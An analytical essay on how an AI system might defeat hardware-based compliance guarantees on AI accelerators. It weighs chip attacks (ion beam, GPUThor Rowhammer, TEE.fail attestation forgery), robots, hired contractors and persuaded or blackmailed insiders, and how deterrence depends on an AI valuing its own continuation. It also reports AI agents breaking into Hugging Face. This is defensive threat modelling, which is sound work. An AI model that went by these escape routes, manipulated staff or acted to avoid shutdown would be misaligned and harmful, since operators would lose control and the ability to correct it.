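The AI system's speed advantage matters most when it needs few chips. In 2010 the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he could read data from an Infineon security chip, the SLE 66 CL PE, using a focused ion beam. *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (Route Fifty, 2010) reports that he spent six months on the project, while *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) gives about nine. Tarnovsky put the commercial cost of the reverse engineering at about $200,000. Once he had developed the technique, he needed six or seven hours per chip, and he told CBS News that the technique would work on the whole family of chips based on the same design.

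Suppose an AI system could cut those six months of development to a day, but could not speed up the work on each chip. An attacker who needed one chip would finish in two days instead of half a year, but one who needed 10,000 chips would still take about seven or eight years with one instrument running day and night. More instruments would shorten this, but the attacker would have to obtain them and find people to run them. Faster development therefore helps an AI system trying to run one hidden copy of itself more than it helps a state trying to unlock a data centre.

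AI agents can already attack software in parallel. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face described many thousands of separate actions across many short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated environments for running code. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were familiar. A thousand copies of an AI system could search a guarantee processor's firmware in the same way, but they would have to take turns using a single ion beam, just as people would.

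Whether an AI system could keep an attack secret is harder to judge. An AI system that runs on somebody else's computers does its planning where the operator can record it, whereas a human engineer can plan in private. But the operator has to read and understand the records, and a busy data centre produces far more than people can read. Physical work also leaves evidence, whoever directs it. *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* notes that invasive attacks leave signs of tampering or even destroy the device. An owner can practise on spare chips in private, but an AI system acting against the owner would have to explain a missing accelerator or get chips from elsewhere.

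The AI system is also a weaker attacker if it depends on the chips it is attacking. If an accelerator shuts down permanently, a company loses some money and can try again on another one, but a model running on that accelerator cannot continue unless another copy is running elsewhere.

### The RP2350 attack, re-scored

ENISA's scoring method can show how much of an attack's difficulty comes from the expertise it requires. The attack on the RP2350 microcontroller scored 27 points for a human laboratory. The new scores below are unofficial illustrations, because the method has no rules for AI attackers.

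In the middle column, an AI system does the analysis and a specialist operates the focused ion beam. In the last column, expertise costs nothing at any stage, which would require an AI system that can either run the instrument itself or coach a beginner through the work. Both columns assume that faster analysis shortens development from one or two weeks to less than one. This estimate is optimistic but possible, given how quickly Zonenberg and colleagues worked out the memory's layout.

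| Factor (identification / exploitation) | Human laboratory | AI analysis, human operator | Free expertise throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 3 / 4 | 2 / 4 | 2 / 4 |
| Expertise | 5 / 4 | 5 / 4 | 0 / 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Access to samples | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Equipment | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 | 5 / 6 |
| Special test samples | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – |
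| **Total** | **27** | **26** | **17** |

If AI only makes the analysis easier, the attacker saves one point. The nine points for expertise remain unless AI replaces the practical skill needed to operate a focused ion beam as well as the theoretical knowledge. Even then, 11 points for equipment and six for time remain, because the attacker still has to obtain the instrument and prepare each chip.

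A total of 17 would normally put the chip in the Basic band, two bands below Moderate, but ENISA adds that an attack with bespoke equipment should count as at least Moderate. ENISA also expects some consistency between the equipment and expertise ratings, so it seems to assume that expensive instruments and rare experts go together. That assumption would fail if expertise were free. If evaluators then regraded the instrument as specialised because attackers can rent one, the total would fall to 13 and the chip would get no rating.

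Attacks that leave the chip intact lose a similar share of their points but need cheaper equipment. Thiebeauld (2015) scored the extraction of a key from a security chip by statistical analysis of, for example, its power use. The total was 26 points: seven for expertise, seven for specialised equipment, six for time and six for closely held knowledge of the design. If an AI system supplied the expertise, the total would fall to 19. The points for design knowledge might also fall if the system could work out the design itself, but someone might then have to open and image a chip, which would add points for equipment.

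The scores omit the greatest weakness of an AI system acting against the owner, which is that it might be unable to touch a single chip. ENISA assumes that the attacker has obtained samples and can study them without a time limit. The general Common Criteria method has a factor called "window of opportunity", but the smartcard version replaces it with an access factor that counts how many chips an attack uses up. That makes sense for bank cards, which criminals can take home. But an accelerator inside somebody else's guarded data centre would get zero points for access, like the RP2350, if the attack needed fewer than ten of them.

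### Does deterrence fail?

Nobody can imprison an AI system, and it usually has no money of its own to lose in a fine. An AI adversary might therefore ignore a guarantee backed only by legal penalties. Tegmark and Omohundro try to avoid this problem with contracts meant to make violations physically impossible, so that compliance does not depend on "fear of sanctions from a court".

An AI system can still be deterred without feeling fear, because a system that plans ahead to reach an aim has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it. If its operators discovered an attack, they could shut it down, retrain it, restrict its access or watch it more closely. Any of these could hinder it more than a fine hinders a large company. In the earlier inequality, *L* is what an attacker loses if discovered. For an AI system, that would be the value it places on continuing to operate as it does now.

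That value could be small. A model that expects its developer to replace it next month, or to retrain it towards different aims, has little to lose by acting now. Success might also be worth far more to an AI system than to a company evading a training cap. The company gets a better product, while the AI system might escape its operators for good by getting one copy onto unmonitored hardware.

The balance is easier to see with numbers. The earlier inequality credits the attacker with the full gain, *V*, whether or not anyone discovers the attack. Suppose instead that discovery also stops the attack. If the costs of the work are small enough to ignore, deterrence then requires *pL* > (1 − *p*)*V*, which means that the probability of discovery must satisfy

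*p* > *V* / (*V* + *L*).

Suppose a company would gain $1 billion from a forbidden training run and lose a $10 billion business if inspectors caught it. A chance of being caught above about 9% would deter it. If an AI system valued success 20 times as much as the present position it would lose if caught, the chance would have to exceed 95%. Random inspections could hardly achieve that if the system needed only one of an owner's 10,000 accelerators, because inspectors would have to examine more than 9,500 of them. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how a future AI system would value either outcome, but inspections that would deter a company can fail to deter an AI system that values a single success highly enough.

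An AI system with many copies may be harder to deter, because one copy has little to lose if others can continue its work. But the copies share the same learned weights, so an operator who catches one attacking has reason to distrust them all. Whether that deters a copy depends on whether it cares what happens to the others.

Defenders also have to know which system was responsible. In the July 2026 attack, Hugging Face recognised that it was dealing with autonomous agents but did not know which model they used. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agent. Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July and OpenAI issued a statement on 21 July, according to SANS Internet Storm Center. If OpenAI had kept quiet, or if the agents had been running on stolen computers, perhaps nobody could have shut them down.

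Ordinary penalties still work when a human owner uses AI as a tool, because people make the decisions. When an AI system directs the owner, penalties work indirectly. A fine would reduce the resources the system can use, and executives who risk prison have a reason to find out what they are approving, although this helps only if they can understand what they learn.

Petrie and Aarne's permanent disablement response depends less on the attacker's motives, because destroying the accelerator in time also takes away what the attacker wanted. It would work equally well against an AI system with nothing to lose. An owner, or an AI system directing one, could still sacrifice hundreds of chips in the hope that the response would fail on one of them. This would be harder for an AI system acting against the owner, because each failed attempt would leave a dead accelerator for the owner to investigate.

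## How far could an AI system get with software, robots and laboratory instruments?

An enclosure that destroys its chip when opened does not protect against attacks that leave the enclosure closed. Attacks on finished chips range from programs that disturb memory, through small devices that plug into a server, to laboratory work on bare silicon. The more physical work an attack requires, the more an AI system would depend on robots, networked instruments or human helpers.

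### Attacks that need only software

Computer memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program accesses the same row thousands of times within a fraction of a second, charge leaks from cells in nearby rows and some of their bits flip. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets a program change data it has no permission to write. Researchers discovered it in the memory of ordinary processors more than ten years ago.

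*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first such attack on a discrete GPU, which has its own separate memory. The researchers attacked NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. They produced only eight flips across the four sections of memory they tested, but a single flip in the right place cut one image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%. Trying 50 placements took about half an hour per model. The card's error correction was off, and NVIDIA recommended switching it on. Error correction stores extra bits alongside the data so that the memory can repair a single flip in a small block and detect a double one.

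A year later, error correction was no longer enough. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported up to 23,500 times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the 2025 attack, on four workstation cards of one generation. With error correction on, an A6000 had about one unrepairable error an hour, and each error made the card unusable until somebody reset it. More seriously, an ordinary user's program gained root access, which is full administrative control of the host computer. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. The attack needed only the computer and its card.

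Neither attack worked on high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor in most large AI accelerators. The 2025 attack caused no bit flips on the A100, and GPUThor caused none on the A30, the only card with such memory in its tests. GPUThor also failed on newer workstation and data-centre cards, including the L4 and L40.

These negative results may not last. The A30 test covered only one gigabyte, and error correction built into the memory of newer accelerators could hide single flips without preventing multiple ones. On the A6000, the average number of flips per memory bank rose from two in 2025 to more than 14,000 in 2026, because the researchers had learned to aim the same attack better. An AI system is well suited to searching for such improvements, because the search allows many attempts and gives a clear signal of success.

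A chip's owner already has root access, so a hardware compliance guarantee meant to bind the owner has to withstand an attacker who controls the host's software. Root access alone would therefore not defeat a well-designed guarantee, and GPUThor would add little for an AI system that assists or directs the owner. It would help an AI system that works against the owner, such as a coding agent that is allowed to run GPU programs but not to administer the server. A model that only answers questions could not use the attack, because the operator's software decides how the GPU accesses its memory.

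Bit flips in the guarantee's own records would threaten it more directly. If the chip kept its count of arithmetic operations in ordinary accelerator memory, an attacker might be able to change the count, though Lin and colleagues did not try this. A guarantee processor with its own memory would avoid the problem, and so would a cryptographic check that detects altered data.

Rowhammer also leaves traces that could alert an operator who was watching, such as a jump in repaired errors or in rows of memory that the card has retired as faulty. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter for repaired errors largely stops rising after a few thousand, and an error that slips past correction never causes the card to retire a row.

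Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUThor in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August, and the exploit code was due to be published on 15 November. OSG (2026), a consortium that supports research computing, passed NVIDIA's new guidance on to its sites, noting that Rowhammer affects memory chips in general and that the attack was not listed in the public catalogue of security flaws. Once the code is public, an AI system only has to adapt a working attack to its target, which is much easier than inventing one.

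### A cheap device on the memory bus

A server's processor usually keeps its data in plug-in memory modules, which it reaches over a set of wires called the memory bus. A trusted execution environment on the processor encrypts the data it sends over this bus. In 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that place a small circuit between a memory module and its slot. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory, and Intel (2025) said both attacks were specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. Weeks later, as The Hacker News (2025) reported, TEE.fail extended this kind of attack to the newer DDR5.

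Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand electronics, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They could read the bus because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can learn to recognise a value without decrypting it. Intel's earlier encryption did not have this weakness, but it protected only 512 megabytes of memory, while the newer version covers a terabyte.

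Chuang and colleagues' main result was extracting an Intel attestation key from a fully updated machine after watching it sign a single report. With this key they could sign false reports for any processor. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part. A dishonest owner already has this control and can reach the memory slots. An AI system working against the owner might gain control of the kernel through software, but it would still need somebody or something to fit the device.

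TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's Confidential Computing, which extends the protected environment on the host processor to the GPU. Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to forge the host's part of the evidence and presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so they did not need a key from the GPU. They could then pass NVIDIA's check while running programs on a GPU with no protection.

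This is a serious problem for using attestation as evidence of compliance. The signed training records that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing use keys from both the host processor and the GPU. A developer with a forged host report might show inspectors a clean record from one machine while doing forbidden work on another. However, TEE.fail did not show that anyone can forge the GPU's own signature, which NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence relies on.

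AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned fixes for the attack, because physical attacks are outside what the product promises to resist. Intel takes the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine, so existing processors will stay vulnerable. Petrie and Aarne had already noted in April 2025 that NVIDIA's Confidential Computing did not claim to withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

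This position makes sense for a cloud customer who trusts the cloud company to guard the building. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a processor is in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only processors on a list of machines known to be in safe places. Neither measure helps if the adversary runs the building, and an adversary who owns the chips usually does.

Academic designs have a similar gap. *SoK*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, reviewed 51 trusted execution environments for accelerators and found that many do not encrypt memory and so cannot resist physical attacks. Most also lacked features needed to ensure that an attestation is correct. High-bandwidth memory is harder to intercept than a plug-in module because it shares a package with the accelerator and has no slot where an attacker could plug in a cheap device. But if a guarantee depends on reports from the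 host processor, the secure enclosure must also cover the host's memory.

### Opening the chip

An attacker who cannot obtain the secret from outside must open the chip. The best public figures for this come from a challenge by Raspberry Pi, which offered a $20,000 prize for breaking its RP2350 microcontroller. Zonenberg and colleagues used an ion beam. At the $200 an hour that a university laboratory charges, even two eight-hour days on the beam would cost $3,200 per chip, far less than the price of a data-centre accelerator.

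Simpler attacks than the ion beam also worked. Other winners of the challenge defeated the chip's protections by disturbing its power supply or by firing a laser at it. Raspberry Pi later revised the chip to address several of the flaws they had found.

None of this gives a price for breaking an accelerator, which has smaller features and might sit in an enclosure that reacts to tampering. An attacker who wants to use the chip without its restrictions, and not just steal its key, would also have to change some circuits while keeping the rest working. A chip could carry many redundant locks to make this harder.

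### How strong are the best enclosures?

An attacker using either the ion beam or the device on the memory bus must get past whatever surrounds the hardware. The strongest commercial enclosures protect the small security processors from IBM and Private Machines that hold the highest FIPS 140 rating, level 4. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that nobody had publicly broken these devices. But they think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

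These two judgements are compatible, because an intelligence agency that broke one of these devices would not publish the result. The makers also say little about how their enclosures work, so outside researchers have less to study. Hobbyists and university groups usually publish what they achieve, so the lack of a public break is reasonable evidence that they find these devices difficult, but it is weak evidence about states. How far an AI system could get depends on which of these attackers' laboratories it could use.

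AI agents can reverse-engineer circuits quickly, so keeping the design secret may also protect less against an AI system than against people. This would not weaken an enclosure that stays secure when its design is public. But even with a reconstructed design, an attacker needs experiments on real devices to learn exactly how the sensors will react.

Such experiments are expensive because a mistake can cause the enclosure to disable the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne would supplement the wire mesh with sensors that detect radiation, lasers, unusual voltages or sudden changes of temperature. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power is off. The enclosure could disable the accelerator by sending a surge of voltage through it or permanently altering thousands of tiny fuses inside it. A more experimental option is to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface.

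Another design makes the secret key depend on the physical properties of the enclosure, so that cutting the wall destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but it may be too slow to stop some attacks by itself. Producing the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. The key also has to pass through wires and temporary storage whenever the chip uses it, and an attacker who could reach them might read it.

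An accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid usually has to pass through the enclosure to cool it, and every opening is a possible way in. An enclosure around a whole server rack would be easier to design than one around each chip, but it would have a larger surface to defend, and a single breach would expose many accelerators.

The need for repairs also makes tampering harder to prevent. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 accelerators that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If technicians must open enclosures to fix such faults, an attacker can disguise tampering as maintenance. The operator could keep the enclosures sealed, but would then need enough spare accelerators inside to tolerate failures.

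### What robots and automated instruments can do

People did the physical work in the memory-bus and ion-beam attacks. To carry out these attacks without people, an AI system would need machines that can remove parts from a server, prepare a chip and operate the laboratory instrument. Automation is much more advanced for some of these jobs than for others.

The instruments are the easiest part, because computers already control electron microscopes and focused ion beams. Chip manufacturers routinely use stored programs to cut and image samples for quality control. These programs work well when every sample is alike and in the expected position. An attacker could use one to open the thousandth copy of a chip, but somebody would have to work out the procedure on the first few copies.

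Researchers have also connected language models to microscopes and let them choose settings and interpret images. This work is closer to what an attacker would need on an unfamiliar chip, but it is still a research demonstration. Automated fault injection, as in *GlitchLab*, is easier because the chip can stay in one place.

Preparing the chip is harder. Automated chemistry and biology laboratories can measure, mix and heat samples around the clock, and in some, software also chooses the next experiment. They work largely because engineers designed the containers, racks and tools around the robots. To reach an accelerator's silicon, someone has to get past screws, cables, cooling plates and glue, then thin a fragile package without cracking it. A company could build a production line to do this for one model of chip, but that would be a separate engineering project, with designers, suppliers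 and a lot of equipment whose purpose someone would have to explain.

Robots routinely make accurate, repetitive movements in fixed settings. They have fetched cartridges in data-centre tape libraries for decades, and machines in electronics factories place thousands of components an hour on circuit boards. Robots that can adapt their movements to an ordinary room are mostly at the demonstration stage. Companies have shown two-armed robots folding laundry, assembling boxes and clearing tables under the control of neural networks, but they choose which videos to publish, and a successful one does not show how often the robot fails.

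An AI-controlled robot could probably fit a small device under a memory module, at least on a workbench. Doing so in a crowded, guarded server rack would be much harder. There appears to be no public demonstration of a robot carrying out an entire memory-bus attack, or of an AI system preparing a sealed chip and extracting its keys without physical help from a person. In late 2026, a person would still be more practical for most of this work.

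Reliability may matter more than dexterity. If an attack has 20 delicate steps and a robot completes each one 98% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% brings the total to about 98%. At the lower rate, an owner with 10,000 chips might tolerate losing a third of them, but an AI system with access to one guarded chip would face a one-in-three chance of destroying it and alerting the operator.

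The AI system also needs access to a robot. If it directs the chip's owner, it can have the owner buy one and describe the purchase as routine automation. If it works against the owner, it would have to take over a robot that is already in the right room with the right tools. A data centre that introduces repair robots should therefore treat their control software as part of its physical security. A hijacked robot could do what a dishonest technician can, although the owner might have better records of its movements.

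### Unlocking 10,000 chips

Automation makes the greatest difference when an attacker has to repeat the same physical work many times. Suppose that unlocking a chip takes *h* hours at one workstation, and that an attacker with *m* stations running day and night wants to unlock *N* chips. Ignoring failures and breakdowns, the work takes

*T* = *Nh* / *m*.

One station spending eight hours on each of 10,000 chips would need 80,000 hours, or about nine years. A hundred stations would need about 33 days. Eight hours is slightly more than Tarnovsky needed for each Infineon security chip, but nobody has published a figure for an accelerator.

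Nine years is too long because the chips would be outdated before the attacker finished. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an accelerator generation stops being useful for the most advanced AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. The attacker would need ten stations to finish within a year. Eight hours of work per chip would therefore stop an attacker with one station, but only delay a state with a hundred.

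People could also keep a hundred stations running around the clock, but it would take 420 operators, since each station runs 168 hours a week and each operator works 40. A company could hardly trust that many people to keep quiet, and each additional person is a risk even for a state that is cheating on a treaty. Automating the stations would remove most of these potential witnesses, which would matter much more than the saving in wages.

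Robots can replace the operators, but the work would still require expensive instruments. If each station needed a $500,000 ion beam, the beams for a hundred stations would cost $50 million, or $5,000 per unlocked chip. Petrie's hypothetical $1 billion project could easily afford that, since it could spend $100,000 per chip. But few companies make such machines, and an order for a hundred might attract attention.

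An attacker who wants only one key would save almost no time by automating the physical work. If developing the attack takes two weeks and carrying it out takes eight hours, the work on the target is only about 2% of the total time, and one skilled helper could do it. With 10,000 chips and one station, the repeated physical work would take more than 99% of the total time.

The table applies the same comparison to the published attacks. The times for 10,000 machines are simple multiplication and assume identical, vulnerable targets.

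| Attack | Equipment | Time for one machine | Time for 10,000 machines | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUThor (software) | None besides the computer and its card | Four days to prepare, then under two minutes | About four days, if all run it at once | Control of the host computer |
| TEE.fail (memory bus) | Under $1,000 | About three minutes | About 21 days of continuous work | A key for forging attestations |
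| RP2350 (ion beam) | Several hundred thousand dollars, or $200 an hour | One to two days, after one to two weeks of development | 10,000–20,000 working days with one instrument | A stored key; the chip is lost |

Software attacks need no robots at any scale, because the attack code can run on each target computer. The memory-bus attack takes so little time per machine that a few technicians could carry it out on every machine in a data centre. Robots would help most with attacks that require hours or days of physical work on each chip.

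TEE.fail is also an exception to the rule that attacking a larger fleet takes more work. One stolen key can sign false reports for any processor, so an attacker might not need to touch the other 9,999 machines. A verifier could limit the damage by noticing that thousands of machines were using the same identity and rejecting that key from then on. A lock that physically stops each accelerator from running does not have this weakness, as long as every chip has its own secret.

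## Could an AI system get people to do the physical work?

An AI system that can send messages and money might use people for physical work, because a person can open a server, carry a chip across town or run a rented ion beam with far less preparation than a robot would need. A contractor might do one paid job without learning what it was for. The system might also persuade, bribe or threaten an insider, such as a data-centre technician, into helping. An ally would understand the plan and help willingly.

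Tegmark and Omohundro think artificial general intelligence will probably be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. They add that giving a small group too much power makes its members targets. They propose building the conditions that must be met before a dangerous action into secure hardware, so that nobody can waive them. This protects decisions better than it protects equipment, because people still have to install, repair and scrap the hardware that checks the conditions.

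### Contractors who do not know the purpose

The best-known case of an AI system hiring somebody comes from a 2023 safety test. OpenAI's GPT-4 met a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and passed it to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that a researcher prompted the model, suggested actions and helped to carry them out, contrary to news reports that the model had decided by itself to hire a human and had invented a cover story. The test showed that a model could help deceive a worker, but not that it could organise the job alone.

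By 2026, AI agents could hire people more directly. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched that February, lets them post jobs, choose workers and release payment. The early jobs were mostly stunts and errands. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, one agent offered $100 to anyone who would hold up a sign saying an AI had paid for it. Demand lagged far behind supply. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* counted more than 160,000 registered workers and 81 agents posting jobs. In October, Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, still called the platform's success symbolic. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* claimed over 787,000 profiles by December, but profiles are free to create.

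*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 jobs publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine had come through channels meant for software. One account had posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests automation, though a person could still have been directing it. The median pay was $25 per worker. Few jobs needed anybody on site; the study reports 14, although its percentage implies about 25. In one, an agent wanted somebody to hand a specific item to a specific person in Barcelona at an exact time.

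Workers saw the task but not its purpose, and could not tell who was employing them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 task posters "human", including every one that had used a software channel. Such a contractor has little reason to suspect anything and little to tell an investigator afterwards.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent that hires people gains all of a human's physical abilities, such as driving cars and moving objects. This is true of everyday abilities, but a stranger hired for $25 cannot walk into a guarded data centre, and most strangers could not prepare a chip for imaging. According to a Forbes report relayed by Financial Express, the listings include setting up hardware in offices and "data closets". That is closer to what an attacker would need, but an office closet is much easier to enter than a building full of accelerators.

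Contractors would be more useful for supporting tasks than for the attack itself. They could buy second-hand accelerators for practice, receive parcels, rent a room or assemble an ordinary-looking circuit board. An AI system acting against the chips' owner lacks the practice hardware, delivery address, workspace and manual labour that they could provide.

A marketplace could screen its jobs for signs of abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules to detect signs such as requests to create accounts in bulk or to move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 jobs, with only one false alarm. This probably overstates their accuracy, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same jobs, and their own list of abusive jobs totals only 35. A request to collect a parcel would also break none of the rules. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore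 argues that filters must consider combinations of harmless-looking steps. To do so, a platform would have to recognise that several jobs belong together, which is difficult if the poster uses multiple accounts or platforms.

### Insiders who give way to pressure

A technician with a pass can reach chips that no contractor can. It is uncertain how easily an AI system could persuade such a person to help, but there is now good evidence on how persuasive these systems are in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to either an AI system or a human persuader without being told which.

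In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When 43 of the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

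In the last experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with one of 18 professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

Giving away a pound is a much smaller step than sabotaging an employer's equipment, which could end a technician's career or send them to prison. The participants had also volunteered to talk to strangers, whereas a technician can ask a colleague about an odd request. The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the fundraisers nor the AI had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading would matter little if an AI system needed only one act on one afternoon, but a great deal if the technician then had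 to keep quiet for a year. The system might be able to renew the effect by talking to the technician every day, but nobody has tested this.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from their speed and the length of their replies. They wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to human speed and length, the systems did no better than the coached debaters. An AI system posing as a human manager would have to write at roughly human speed and length to avoid detection. It would then be about as persuasive as a very well-prepared person, which is still a serious threat.

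Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied barely correlated with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Training staff to spot lies in a chat window may therefore achieve little. Requiring them to confirm unusual instructions by another route, such as telephoning a supervisor they know, works even if the lie is convincing.

There is less evidence that an AI system could use bribery or blackmail to get people to do physical work. It would need money for a bribe that its operator had not noticed was missing. Blackmail would require a secret, which the system might come across while handling a company's email. In August 2026, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute reportedly included cases in which AI systems put unsanctioned pressure on real people.

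Vetting can help against bribery and blackmail, because background checks look for debts, undisclosed contacts and past dishonesty, all of which make a person easier to bribe or blackmail. It is less useful against persuasion, because the AI systems' advantage over human persuaders in the experiments was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so no obvious type of employee would be safe to hire. Vetting also does not stop an honest technician from following a forged work order.

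### How much does a two-person rule add?

Under a two-person rule, nobody may work on a protected server alone. To see how much this helps, suppose that an AI system approaches employees one after another. Each has a probability *s* of agreeing to help and a probability *r* of reporting the approach, and otherwise ignores it. If there are plenty of employees and they decide independently, the AI system finds one helper before anybody reports it with probability

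*s* / (*s* + *r*).

If it needs two helpers, the probability is the square of this.

Suppose that 5% of employees would agree to help and 50% would report the approach. The AI system would have about a 9% chance of finding one helper before someone reported it, and less than a 1% chance of finding two. If only 5% would report, because most people delete strange messages, those chances rise to 50% and 25%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the rule depends on staff reporting approaches they turn down. Employers could encourage reporting by making it quick and never punishing mistaken reports.

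The calculation assumes both employees know they are doing something wrong. If a forged work order deceives the first, it will probably deceive the second too, since both see the same instructions. The second employee needs a separate record to check, such as a fault log that the AI system cannot edit. Concentrated power is also a concern with the staff who approve licences, which is a reason to divide control of the licence keys among several people.

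### Willing allies

An ally might be an engineer who believes that an AI system deserves its freedom, or a company or state that expects to profit from its success. A company or state would bring its own laboratory and staff, so defenders would face an adversary much like the chip owner. A lone engineer would bring skill and perhaps an access pass. Allies already know what the work is for, so they will not discover its purpose partway through and report it. They may also accept risks that no contractor would take for $25.

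Nobody seems to have measured how many people would knowingly help an AI system break its restrictions. Looking for them would be dangerous for the system, because it would have to reveal part of its plan before finding out how the other person would react. Investigators could exploit this by posing as allies, as police officers pose as hired killers, and the system would have no easy way to check who it was talking to.

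### Can an AI system coach a beginner?

If an AI system could talk an ordinary person through preparing a chip and operating an ion beam, it could choose helpers for their obedience or ignorance, whether or not they had any training. The 17-point score for the RP2350 attack depended on this kind of coaching, or on an AI system that could run the instrument itself.

The best test of coaching is a biology experiment. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Half could use the internet without AI, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the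 safety filters switched off.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759). Participants with AI succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), and they tended to get further before failing. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how a movement should look.

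With so few successes in either group, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. From a combined analysis of all the tasks, they estimate that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for those models and those novices, but a smaller, useful one is still possible.

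Some of the result should carry over to chip work. Thinning a package without cracking it is a manual skill, and a written description is a poor substitute for practice. A novice would also have fewer chances to learn, because participants in the trial could repeat a task as often as they liked, whereas a mistake on a guarded accelerator could destroy it. In other ways, chips may be easier. Silicon does not die if left unattended over a weekend, and an ion beam produces images on a computer that a model can inspect directly, whereas 40% of the trial participants with AI never uploaded an image.

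The difficulty also varies between attacks. The memory-bus attack on server processors needed tweezers and a simple soldering iron, so a patient hobbyist might manage the assembly with good instructions. No comparable trial seems to exist for either kind of hardware work. The trial is also weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 could teach, because most of the models it used dated from the first half of 2025 and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks.

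An AI system could avoid the need for coaching by hiring an expert, such as a staff member at a university laboratory that rents out its ion beam. But an expert who images chips is far more likely than a courier to recognise a security chip and ask who owns it. A false story about routine fault analysis might satisfy some laboratories. Still, it is hard to find someone who has the skill to do the work but doesn't realise what the chip is, and this may protect the guarantee better than the shortage of skill alone.

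### Would somebody talk?

Simple arithmetic supports Petrie and Aarne's assumption that the risk of whistleblowing will keep a company's plot small. If a plot involves *n* people, and each independently has a probability *q* of reporting it, the probability of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 20 helpers are each 5% likely to report, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the 5% applied to each year of a three-year project, the probability would be 95%. Running a hundred workstations around the clock would take 420 operators, and even if each were only 1% likely to report, the probability that at least one would is over 98%.

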